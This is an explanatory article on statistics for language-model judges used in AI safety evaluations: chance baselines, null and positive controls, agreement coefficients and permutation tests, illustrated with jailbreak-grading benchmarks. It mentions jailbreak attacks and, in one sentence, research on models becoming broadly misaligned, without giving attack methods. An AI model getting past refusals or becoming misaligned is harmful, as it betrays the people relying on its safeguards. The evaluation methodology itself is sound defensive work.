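# Chance baselines and null tests for language model judges in safety evaluations

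## What does a language model judge do, and what is a null test?

A language model judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. Safety evaluators use judges because one evaluation can produce thousands of replies, more than people can read, and because an ordinary program cannot determine whether a reply helped with a harmful request. The practice took shape when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Judges are now routine, and NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, allows for them wherever a program cannot verify an answer, provided that evaluators compare a representative sample of the grades with human judgements.

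A good result in that comparison can still mislead, because a judge's grades can match human grades for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, most of the safe replies in a test set may happen to be short or to open with an apology.

### What goes in and what comes out

A judge that scores a single answer receives a request, one reply and a rubric (the written criteria for each grade), and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Tests of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model past its refusals, mostly use yes-or-no verdicts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents such a judge as a function J(R; P), which takes a reply R and the original harmful request P and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise.

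When a judge compares answers, it receives one request with two replies and picks the better one or, if the prompt allows, declares a tie. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven models choose the safer of two completions or declare them equal. Zheng and colleagues noted drawbacks to both comparing answers and scoring them one at a time. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models under test, while single scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift more when the judge model changes.

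Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define a judge as a whole configuration: the model's exact weights, the template that formats its input, the rubric, the sampling settings, the parser (the code that extracts a verdict from the model's text) and the software that serves the model. Changing any of these makes a new judge. Their parser has four possible outputs for a pair: first, second, tie and invalid. They decline to evaluate a configuration if more than 1% of its output is invalid. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise treats the parser's failures and fallback rules as part of a judge's reliability. These matter because if a parser counts every unreadable verdict as "safe", the attack success rate drops even if the tested model's replies stay the same.

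Safety researchers configure judges in many different ways. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) ran two popular judges on the same 5.3 million replies and found that their results differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models.

### From verdicts to rates

Suppose a film website runs a chat assistant instructed never to reveal how a film ends. A tester sends it 100 requests, each a different attempt to get it to reveal an ending, and a judge labels each reply "revealed" or "kept". If the judge labels 38 replies "revealed", the attack success rate is 38%.

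The website then builds a new version, runs the same 100 requests, and has the judge pick which version's reply to each request hides the ending better. The new version wins 50 comparisons, the old one wins 30, and 20 are ties. The new version's win rate is 50% if ties count as losses, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% if ties are dropped. All three conventions are defensible, so readers need to know which one the tester used to interpret the win rate.

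These facts describe only the judge's output. To learn which replies gave the ending away, the tester needs ground truth, which is a label to check each verdict against. The label can come from human annotators or from a fact that someone can verify. If two people read all 100 replies and agree that 30 gave the ending away, the judge's 38% is eight percentage points too high.

Ground truth is useful only if the definition behind it is sound. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" prompts on political activities from an earlier jailbreak study, which had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category. They found that compliance would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so even an accurate judge could not have measured safety with those prompts.

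### Signal, random noise and structured noise

The signal is the part of a judge's scores that depends on the property under test, here whether the reply revealed the ending. Everything else is noise, which measurement science has long divided into random and systematic error. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Metrologists generally assume that random error averages out to zero.

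Structured noise is a judge's counterpart of systematic error. It is regular, repeatable variation in scores that does not depend on the property being judged. For example, the film judge might tend to flag long replies that discuss the plot in detail without revealing the ending. If it flags the same replies on a second run, its scores are stable, but they partly measure length.

More data does not help with this. With 100 replies, the usual 95% interval around the judge's 38% runs from roughly 28% to 48%, which contains the true 30%. With 10,000 replies of the same kind, it runs from 37% to 39%, well above the true value. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the general point that extra tasks make a biased conclusion more precise without changing the bias.

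Repeating the verdict on each item fails for the same reason. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a preference for whichever answer comes first can skew the majority verdict even after many trials. Testers know about this bias and can cancel it by showing each pair in both orders. A bias that many judges share is harder to notice, because a panel of judges will reproduce it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at .87 with the raw length of its replies, compared with .44 for human raters of the same material.

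Structured noise can pass for signal. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give a hypothetical case in which 80% of the safe replies in a human-labelled dataset contain an apology. A judge that only detects apologies would match the human labels well there, so testing on that dataset would not reveal the problem. On other data, favouring apologies may be useless or harmful. The same can happen with length. In the human preference data behind *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges depend on prompt wording, annotators preferred the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs on RewardBench, a public test set of answer pairs. A rule that always picks the longer answer would therefore look like a reasonably good judge on the first dataset but score at most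 about 40% on RewardBench.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

A yes-or-no verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. For the film assistant the counts might look like this:

| | Judge returns "revealed" | Judge returns "kept" |
|---|---|---|
| Ending revealed (30 replies) | 24 hits | 6 misses |
| Ending kept (70 replies) | 14 false alarms | 56 correct rejections |

The miss rate is the share of bad replies that the judge passes, 6 of 30 or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good replies that it flags, 14 of 70, also 20%. (Many papers report sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.) The two rates fix the score that a tester should expect:

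expected attack success rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Here that gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Overall agreement with the human labels is 80%. That sounds respectable, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) object in *Reliability without Validity* that raw agreement, unlike measures such as Cohen's kappa, does not correct for chance.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still compare them unfairly. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a miss rate of 24% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the system that looks safer, and rates of 10% and 30% on the other.

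Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception and which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies to language models, separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells signal from noise, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before answering yes. In its simplest form, sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. For the two systems, d′ is about 1.7 and 1.8, so the judge distinguishes harmful from safe replies about equally well on both. The 14-point gap arises almost entirely because the judge needs less evidence to flag replies from the second system.

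This happens with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, a mistake that was rare on other models.

Beyer and colleagues warn that false alarms also accumulate when an attacker gets many tries and needs only one success. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 2%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tries, and so the model's measured attack success rate, is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

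A judge can correctly flag a bad reply by chance. For example, a judge that flags nearly everything will flag most of the bad replies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other systems' recommendations, therefore also records whether the stated reason for a rejection names the rule that was broken.

### Blanks and controls

Chemists face a version of this problem because an instrument's reading may come from the substance of interest or from a dirty tube, so they run blanks. Eurachem's *Blanks in Method Validation* (2025), a guide for analytical laboratories, describes a procedural blank as a sample that goes through every step of the analysis without the material under test, often with water in its place. Any reading must then come from the reagents, the equipment or the handling. A sample blank is real material, such as urine, without the drug that the laboratory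 is looking for. Eurachem acknowledges that sample blanks can be hard to find but considers them necessary for a realistic estimate of interference.

A null test does the same for a judge. The tester removes the signal, leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged, and checks what the judge still reports. An empty reply resembles the procedural blank. A long, chatty reply about a film's cast and music that doesn't mention the ending resembles the sample blank. It is more informative than an empty reply because it keeps the features that might mislead the judge. For a judge that compares answers, the simplest null input is the same answer twice, and the right verdict is a tie.

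In epidemiology, *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) makes this requirement explicit. A negative control for detecting bias must have no causal link to the effect under study, and it must share the sources of bias that could distort the real result. The second condition is easier to neglect. If reply length biases a judge, a null test made up of one-line replies will not reveal that bias, so passing it proves very little.

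Passing a null test is also not enough to show that a judge works, because a broken judge can pass. A judge that always answers "tie" gets a perfect result on identical answers, and a judge that always answers "safe" never raises a false alarm. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer fixed at one reading, which no irrelevant change can affect.

The remedy is a positive control, an input with a known fault or difference that a working judge must detect. For the film judge, the tester could paste the ending into a reply and check that the verdict changes. In *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) pair a null test with a positive control in the same way, in a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer. Some wells receive no compound and should show no inhibition, while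 others receive an antibiotic known to block biofilm completely. If either set gives an unexpected result, the results for the new compounds may be unreliable.

Usami and colleagues show why a tester should read the two results together. On a small set of constructed tasks, one of their judges picked a winner in 26% of its verdicts on answers of equal quality. A stricter prompt reduced that to zero. But when the answers differed by a single requirement, the share of cases in which the judge found the better one also fell, from 94% to 50%, and the lost verdicts became ties. The stricter prompt may have done little more than make the judge reluctant to pick a winner.

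A tester can remove the signal from the replies (as in these examples), break the link between verdicts and labels, or measure how well a rule scores without reading for meaning. Each approach excludes a different explanation for a good score.

| Test | What the tester does | Alternative explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| No-information score | Works out what a constant or random verdict would score on the same data and metric | The score reflects the base rate of harmful replies, or the way the metric works |
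| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the ground-truth labels at random many times and recomputes the agreement | Verdicts and labels matched by luck |
| Identical or irrelevant answers | Gives the judge inputs with nothing to find | The judge produces preferences or alarms from answer order, default responses or parser faults |
| Surface-only baseline | Predicts the labels from length, formatting or tone alone | Those surface cues are enough to explain the agreement |
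| Controlled edits | Changes either the property or one surface cue and holds the rest fixed | The verdict follows something that merely accompanies the property |

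## What would a judge that knows nothing score?

A tester can calculate a no-information score before running any judge. Suppose a judge ignores the replies and flags a share q of them at random. If a share p of the replies is harmful (the base rate), this judge flags a share q of the harmful replies and the same share of the safe ones. As shares of all replies, its hits are pq, its misses p(1 − q), its false alarms (1 − p)q and its correct rejections (1 − p)(1 − q). The chance baseline is the score calculated from these four numbers, and it varies a good deal from metric to metric.

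### Five metrics and their baselines

- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, so it is hits plus correct rejections.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the hit rate). It simplifies to 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Correct rejections do not enter into it.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate.
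- Cohen's kappa is (A − E) / (1 − E). A is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement to expect if the judge and the ground truth assigned labels independently, each at its own rate: E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is for judges that return a score, such as 1 to 10. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful reply gets a higher harm score than a random safe one, with a tie worth half. For a yes-or-no judge it equals balanced accuracy.

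Putting the uninformed judge's four numbers into these definitions gives the following baselines.

| Uninformed judge | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" (q = 0) | 1 − p | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Always "harmful" (q = 1) | p | 2p / (1 + p) | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Fair coin (q = ½) | ½ | 2p / (1 + 2p) | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Coin matched to the base rate (q = p) | p² + (1 − p)² | p | ½ | 0 | ½ |

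The last three columns never change. The baselines for accuracy and F1 depend on the base rate, so a tester should compare a judge with the best uninformed judge, not just with a coin flip. For accuracy, the best uninformed judge always gives the more common label. For F1, it always answers "harmful", however rare harmful replies are.

In the film example, 30 of 100 replies revealed the ending. Always answering "kept" would score 70%, so the film judge's 80% is only ten points higher. The judge's F1 is .71, compared with .46 for always answering "revealed", and its kappa is .56.

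A judge is more accurate than "always safe" only if more than half of its flags are right, because the two give different verdicts only on the replies that the judge flags. The film judge passes this check, since 24 of its 38 flags were right.

### Chance with ties

When a judge compares two answers and has to pick a winner, guessing at random scores 50%. The baseline can be lower if the judge may declare a tie. Suppose every pair has a better answer and a tie counts as a miss. A judge that declares ties at random on a share t of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest scores (1 − t)/2. If it picks among "first", "second" and "tie" with equal probability, it scores 33%. Giving half credit for ties, or dropping them, brings the baseline back to 50%.

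With the strict prompt that Usami and colleagues tried, the judge did far better than chance. It picked the better answer only half the time, but it declared a tie in at least 44% of cases, and random guessing with the same rate of ties would pick the better answer at most 28% of the time.

A judge that always answers "tie" scores the share of pairs that really are equal. If a tester shows each pair in both orders and gives credit only when the judge picks the better answer both times, a judge that flips a coin each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero.

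### One judge at two base rates

Take a judge with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and give it two sets of 1,000 replies.

| | 500 harmful | 50 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 450 | 45 |
| Misses | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Correct rejections | 450 | 855 |
| Accuracy | .90 | .90 |
| Accuracy of "always safe" | .50 | .95 |
| F1 | .90 | .47 |
| Balanced accuracy | .90 | .90 |
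| Kappa | .80 | .43 |

In the second set the judge flags 140 replies, or 14%. Expected agreement is therefore .05 × .14 + .95 × .86 = .824, and kappa is (.90 − .824) / (1 − .824), or about .43. The judge's accuracy is 90%, compared with 95% for "always safe" and an expected 90.5% for flagging 5% of the replies at random.

The judge is equally good at telling harmful from safe replies in both sets. But in the second, 95 of its 140 flags are wrong, and it reports an attack success rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%. (A tester who knows the two error rates can correct for this.)

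Real test sets often look like the second column. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges at Meta, tested on 1,000 labelled replies, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy, .90 to .85, and also scores higher on F1 and kappa. A judge that always answered "safe" would have had an accuracy of .92, above both. A has the higher balanced accuracy, .81 to .75.

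Collot and colleagues think A is the right choice for comparing models. Their argument uses Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. The measured difference between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by J, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to 6.1 points under A and 4.9 under B. In their simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

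A's lead is smaller here than it looks. Its extra false alarms add random noise as well as bias, and near this base rate the two judges would need almost the same number of replies to detect a small difference between models. The argument also depends on a judge making errors at the same rates on both models, and the example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows that the rates may differ.

### Safety judges against the baselines

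*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of jailbreak attacks, compared six judges on replies that three experts had labelled. The set contains 110 unsafe and 190 safe replies, so a judge that always answers "safe" scores 63%. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 72.0%, about a quarter of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. The HarmBench judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, scored 78.3%, and Llama Guard 2 scored 87.7%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same comparison and puts the two best judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, above 90%. A rule that matched set phrases scored 56.0%, below the 63% baseline.

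A judge that scores at or below the constant baseline may still have some signal. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword judge agreed with human labels on 62 of 100 replies. The judge's published error rates imply that 62 of the replies were safe, so a judge that always answered "safe" would also have scored 62%. The keyword judge caught 33 of the 38 harmful replies but wrongly flagged 33 of the 62 safe ones. Its balanced accuracy was .67, so it had some signal, and its low agreement came mostly from flagging too many safe replies.

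In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran four safety judges released in 2024 on a balanced subset of 100 replies from the JailbreakBench set, before restyling the replies. The last column below gives kappa, which is 2 × accuracy − 1 because expected agreement on a balanced set is always ½.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
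| WildGuard | .93 | .93 | .02 | .12 | .86 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | .92 | .92 | .04 | .12 | .84 |
| HarmBench | .83 | .84 | .12 | .22 | .66 |
| ShieldGemma | .70 | .63 | .50 | .10 | .40 |
| Always "unsafe" | .50 | .67 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "safe" | .50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

ShieldGemma's F1 is lower than that of a judge that calls everything unsafe. Its accuracy is still 20 points above chance and its kappa is .40, so it can distinguish unsafe replies from safe ones better than chance. Its F1 is low because it misses half of the unsafe replies, and F1 does not count the 90% of safe replies that it correctly clears. With the same error rates on the full 300 replies, its F1 would be about .60, against .54 for "always unsafe". An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the base rate is reported with it.

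### How many right answers beat a coin?

An uninformed judge can also get lucky on a small test. On 100 balanced items, a fair coin gets 58 or more right 6.7% of the time and 59 or more right 4.4% of the time, so a judge needs at least 59 to beat a coin at the one-sided 5% level. All four judges above score well above that. The threshold is 15 on a 20-item test and 527 on a 1,000-item test.

Falling short of the threshold is weak evidence against a judge. A judge with a true accuracy of 60% would get fewer than 59 right on almost four tests in ten. Passing can also mislead if the tester tried many judges and reported the best. With 20 useless judges whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, which ten rewordings of one request are not.

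On an unbalanced set, a coin flip is too weak a baseline. To test a judge against "always safe", the tester can apply the same binomial calculation to the flagged replies alone. The film judge got 24 of its 38 flags right and would need 25 to pass, so its ten-point lead over "always kept" could just about be luck. There is much less doubt that its flags carry some signal, since it flagged 80% of the replies that gave the ending away and only 20% of the others.

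### The dispute over kappa

People use kappa because it gives every uninformed judge a score of zero. However, *AdversaBench* (2026), a system for automated attack testing, warns that kappa collapses when one verdict dominates the labels, as happens when a weak model fails nearly every test. If every label is the same, the formula divides zero by zero, so *Whose Safety?* (2026) had to leave kappa out for one set of papers.

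The usual verbal scale makes this worse. On it, values from .41 to .60 are "moderate" and values from .61 to .80 are "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch, who invented the scale, admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary. The judge in the base-rate example falls from the top of "substantial" to the bottom of "moderate" even though its error rate stays the same.

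Several alternatives to kappa keep its form, (A − E) / (1 − E), but compute the expected agreement E differently. In the table, m is the average of the base rate p and the flag rate q. The last two columns show each coefficient's value on the set with 5% harmful replies.

| Coefficient | Expected agreement E | Judge with 10% error rates | "Always safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | .43 | 0 |
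| Scott's pi | m² + (1 − m)² | .42 | −.03 |
| PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) | ½ | .80 | .90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2m(1 − m) | .88 | .95 |

Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles missing labels and more than two raters, is almost the same as Scott's pi in this simple case.

AC1 and PABAK are popular replacements for kappa. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 because a few mistakes on its lopsided data would bring kappa close to zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of judges, reports AC1 and PABAK instead of kappa for the same reason. But as the table shows, both coefficients rank "always safe" above a judge that catches 90% of the harmful replies. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) treats a PABAK of .70 or more as strong agreement between judge and humans. For a yes-or-no question, .70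 means 85% raw agreement, so a judge that always gives the more common label passes if that label covers at least 85% of the items.

A small example shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose two raters each flag 2 of 100 replies as harmful, with no overlap. They agree on 96 replies, so AC1 is .96 and PABAK is .92, but kappa is −.02. Someone who mainly wants to know whether the raters clear the same replies may find kappa far too harsh. For a safety evaluation, kappa seems closer to the truth because the raters did not agree on any harmful reply.

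Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, do not call any one coefficient the best. They note that AC1 and PABAK can be positive even when annotators label at random, and that each coefficient measures something different. They advise researchers to choose one in advance and report it with raw agreement, the base rate of each label and at least one other coefficient.

Others would not use kappa to evaluate classifiers at all. Collot and colleagues argue that it measures consistency between raters, which is the wrong quantity when the ground truth is known. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, found cases with unbalanced classes in which a worse classifier gets a higher kappa. They compare kappa with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) divided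 by the square root of the product of the numbers of harmful, safe, flagged and unflagged replies. This coefficient is zero for a random judge and undefined for one that always gives the same verdict. Like kappa, it depends on the base rate, and it falls from .80 to .50 in the base-rate example.

AC1 and PABAK are poor tests of whether a judge has any signal, because an uninformed judge can score highly on both. Kappa is fine for this within one dataset, but comparing kappas across datasets with different base rates is risky. Reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately avoids most of these problems, though the miss rate is imprecise when there are few harmful replies. With 5 misses among 50 harmful replies, its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%.

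### Raw and corrected agreement in an early study

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) showed in *Judging the Judges* that raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. They had eleven language models and two text-matching rules grade nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, with reference answers supplied. Nearly all the judges had high raw agreement with humans. Llama-3 8B, for instance, agreed on more than 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was only .59.

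The base rate explains most of the difference. Human graders marked about 70% of the answers correct, so a judge that always answered "correct" would have agreed with them about 70% of the time. Llama-3 8B was also lenient, giving the smallest Llama-2 base model a score of 76% where humans gave 62.5%. In the study, judges with more than 90% raw agreement could still be over 10 points away from the human score, while judges with a pi above .80 stayed within about 5 points.

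Thakur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa in an earlier version and then switched to Scott's pi. Cohen's kappa calculates expected agreement from each rater's own rate of saying "correct", so it only partly penalizes a judge for being more lenient than the humans. Scott's pi assumes that both raters share one rate, so it gives a lower score when their rates differ. The keyword judge above, which flagged 66 replies while humans flagged 38, gets a kappa of .29 and a pi of .24.

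They also modelled each judge as a mixture of a perfect grader and an uninformed one. With probability P the judge gives the right verdict, and otherwise it flips a biased coin. Solving for P gives the hit rate plus the correct-rejection rate minus one, which is Youden's J again. For Llama-3 8B, P was .63, and the coin came up "correct" 74% of the time. The model is a simplification, since real judges do not guess at random on the items they find hard, but it lets us read J as the share of items the judge grades without guessing.

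Judges with low agreement sometimes still ranked models accurately. A rule that only checked whether the reply contained a reference answer had a pi of .64, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as humans did. Its errors were consistent across models, so they changed the scores but had little effect on the order.

### Human agreement as a reference point

Evaluators often compare a judge's agreement with the agreement between people. The three JailbreakBench experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, and the trivia graders matched their majority vote 98.5% of the time, with a pi of .96. The best judge in the trivia study was about 8 points of pi lower. This comparison is useful because 90% agreement is good on a task where people agree 91% of the time but mediocre on one where they agree 99% of the time.

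Human agreement is not a strict ceiling on a judge's score, though. Suppose three annotators are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of items, but their majority vote is right on 99.3%, so a perfect judge would match the majority far more often than the annotators match each other. Comparing each annotator with the majority instead inflates the human score relative to the judge's, because the annotator's own vote counts toward the majority and the judge's does not.

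Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, for example if the guidelines lead them all to the same mistake. Menzner and Leidner caution that agreement doesn't prove that labels are valid or that they set an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

### High accuracy on mostly easy items

Newer judges score much higher on tasks like the trivia one, but a high average can hide much lower accuracy on ambiguous items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models in 60 configurations on 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5% overall but 64.4% on the 47 items they class as ambiguous. Those items make up 8% of the set and accounted for 79% of the errors.

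The average configuration scored 64.4% on these items, but a judge that always answered "incorrect" would have scored at least 68%, so a coin flip is again the wrong baseline. Two configurations of Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly accepted 64 answers between them, so at least one of them wrongly accepted 32 or more. At least 32 of the 47 answers must therefore have been wrong.

The study's labelling method affects both figures. Where at least 90% of the configurations agreed, their majority verdict became the ground truth, and people labelled only the remaining 47 items. All 60 configurations agreed on 429 items, so none could be marked wrong there. With the items divided this way, average accuracy could not have fallen below 90%, whatever the right answers were. Items counted as ambiguous because the judges disagreed about them, which guarantees a lower score on those items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff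 acknowledge that relying on the judges' consensus weakens their accuracy results. The 64.4% is still the more informative figure, because it comes from the only items whose answers people checked.

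## How does a permutation test work, and what does it rule out?

A coin is a poor stand-in for most judges, because few of them flag exactly half of the replies. A permutation test measures what luck could do for the particular judge under study. The tester keeps the judge's verdicts, deals out the ground-truth labels again at random, and counts how often the random labels match the verdicts as well as the real ones do. This needs no new calls to the judge. (Pairing answers with the wrong question does, because it changes what the judge reads.)

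### The procedure

1. Choose a statistic that rises as verdicts and labels agree more, such as accuracy or AUC.
2. Compute it with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels across the replies, leave the verdicts in place, and compute it again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. Call the number of shuffles m, and let b be the number that score at least as high as the real labels.
5. Report p = (1 + b) / (m + 1).

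If the labels were unrelated to the verdicts, a permutation test would give a p-value of .05 or less at most 5% of the time.

The film judge flagged 38 of 100 replies, including 24 of the 30 that gave the ending away. When a tester shuffles the labels marking which replies gave the ending away, an average of 11.4 of the 30 labels land on flagged replies, and fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 puts 20 or more there. If the tester runs 9,999 shuffles, almost certainly none will reach 24, and the tester will report p = 1/10,000.

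The average accuracy over the shuffles is 54.8%, which is the expected agreement E in Cohen's kappa. The permutation test adds the probability of beating that average by chance by at least as much as the judge does. For a yes-or-no judge, the choice of metric doesn't affect the p-value. Shuffling changes neither the number of harmful replies nor the number of flags, so the number of hits (harmful replies that are flagged) determines the whole table, and accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and kappa all increase with it.

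The test also accounts for the base rate. A judge that always answers "kept" scores 70% on the film data under every shuffle, so its p-value is 1.

The extra one in the formula counts the real labelling as one of the arrangements, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains. Many researchers leave it out and report b/m. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that this makes false positives too common. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, b/m gives a false positive 9.5% of the time, and the corrected formula 4.8%. The omission does most harm when someone runs many tests. In the paper's example from genetics, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and no gene has any effect. About 30 genes will still get a p-value of zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple testing.

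### An exact case with eight replies

On a very small set the tester can list every arrangement. Suppose 4 of 8 replies are harmful and the judge gives those four the highest harm scores. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight carry the label "harmful", and only one of them matches the judge's top four. So p = 1/70, or about .014. (The real labelling is already among the 70, so nothing needs adding.)

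The arithmetic is the same as in an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) analyses in detail. Fisher prepared eight cups of tea, four with the milk poured first, and asked a woman to pick out those four by taste. Someone guessing would pick all four correctly with probability 1/70, and at least three with probability 17/70, or 24%. With this statistic, a judge tested on eight replies has to classify every one correctly to pass.

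A finer statistic, such as AUC, helps a little. Suppose the judge ranks one safe reply fourth and the last harmful one fifth. Three of the top four replies are then harmful, and a test based on that count gives p = 17/70, or about .24. The AUC is 15/16, and only two of the 70 arrangements have an AUC at least that high, so p = 2/70, or about .029. The tester has to choose the statistic before seeing the result, because picking whichever gives the lower p-value makes false positives more common.

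### When is a shuffle fair?

Fisher presented the cups in random order, so under pure guessing every arrangement was equally likely. Hemerik and Goeman call this a randomization test because the order was randomized, and they reserve "permutation test" for data that nobody randomized. Nobody randomizes which replies are harmful, so a permutation test of a judge has to assume exchangeability instead. This means assuming that if the verdicts carry no information about the labels, every shuffled labelling was as likely to occur as the real one.

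Exchangeability usually fails when replies come in clusters. Suppose there are ten prompts with ten replies each, and five prompts produce only harmful replies while the other five produce only safe ones. A judge that reacts only to a prompt's topic, not to harm, flags every reply to five of the prompts. Half of the time, at least three of those five will happen to be prompts that produce harmful replies, and the judge will get at least 60 of the 100 replies right. A plain shuffle of the 100 labels then gives p of about .04 or less, so the judge passes the test at the .05 level even though it can't detect harm.

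All replies to one prompt share a label here, so each permutation has to relabel them together. That leaves 252 ways to label five of the ten prompts as harmful. Matching three of the five harmful prompts gives p = .50, matching four gives .10, and only matching all five gives a small value (.004). *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) takes the same approach to repeated measurements of people. When a trait is fixed for each person, its method shuffles the trait between people and gives each person's new value to all of their measurements.

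Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show that clustering can badly distort test results with real language models. They had models play shoppers and say whether they wanted a product, with each message worded in several ways. To create a case with no true difference, they split 50 wordings of one message about sneakers into two halves and compared them. Standard tests that treated the shoppers as independent found a difference in more than 80% of runs under some settings, when they should have done so in 5%. A wording that appeals to one simulated shopper tends to appeal to the others, so extra shoppers add much less evidence than they would if their answers were independent. Helm and Priebe's permutation test instead swaps the two message labels for a whole wording at a time, across all shoppers, and it kept the error rate near or below 5%.

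Jailbreak prompts tend to cluster. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) points out that people often build adversarial prompts step by step around one vulnerability, and that near-duplicates add little information after the first. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses judged replies to study how narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned. It treats each prompt, not each reply, as a unit, so its 50 replies to each of eight main questions count as eight units, not 400.

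The right shuffle depends on the structure of the data.

| Structure | What goes wrong with a plain shuffle | Fairer shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Many replies to each prompt, all with the prompt's label | Each prompt counts many times over | Move the label of the whole prompt |
| Many replies to each prompt, with mixed labels | A judge can pass by recognising dangerous prompts | Shuffle within each prompt |
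| Replies from several models | A judge can pass by recognising the worst model's style | Shuffle within each model |
| Each pair of answers judged in both orders | Each pair counts twice | Keep both verdicts attached to one label |

Testers should not keep only the shuffles that look well mixed. Hemerik and Goeman warn against using only "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each class into the other. Leaving out the rest tends to produce far too many false positives.

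### Three things to shuffle

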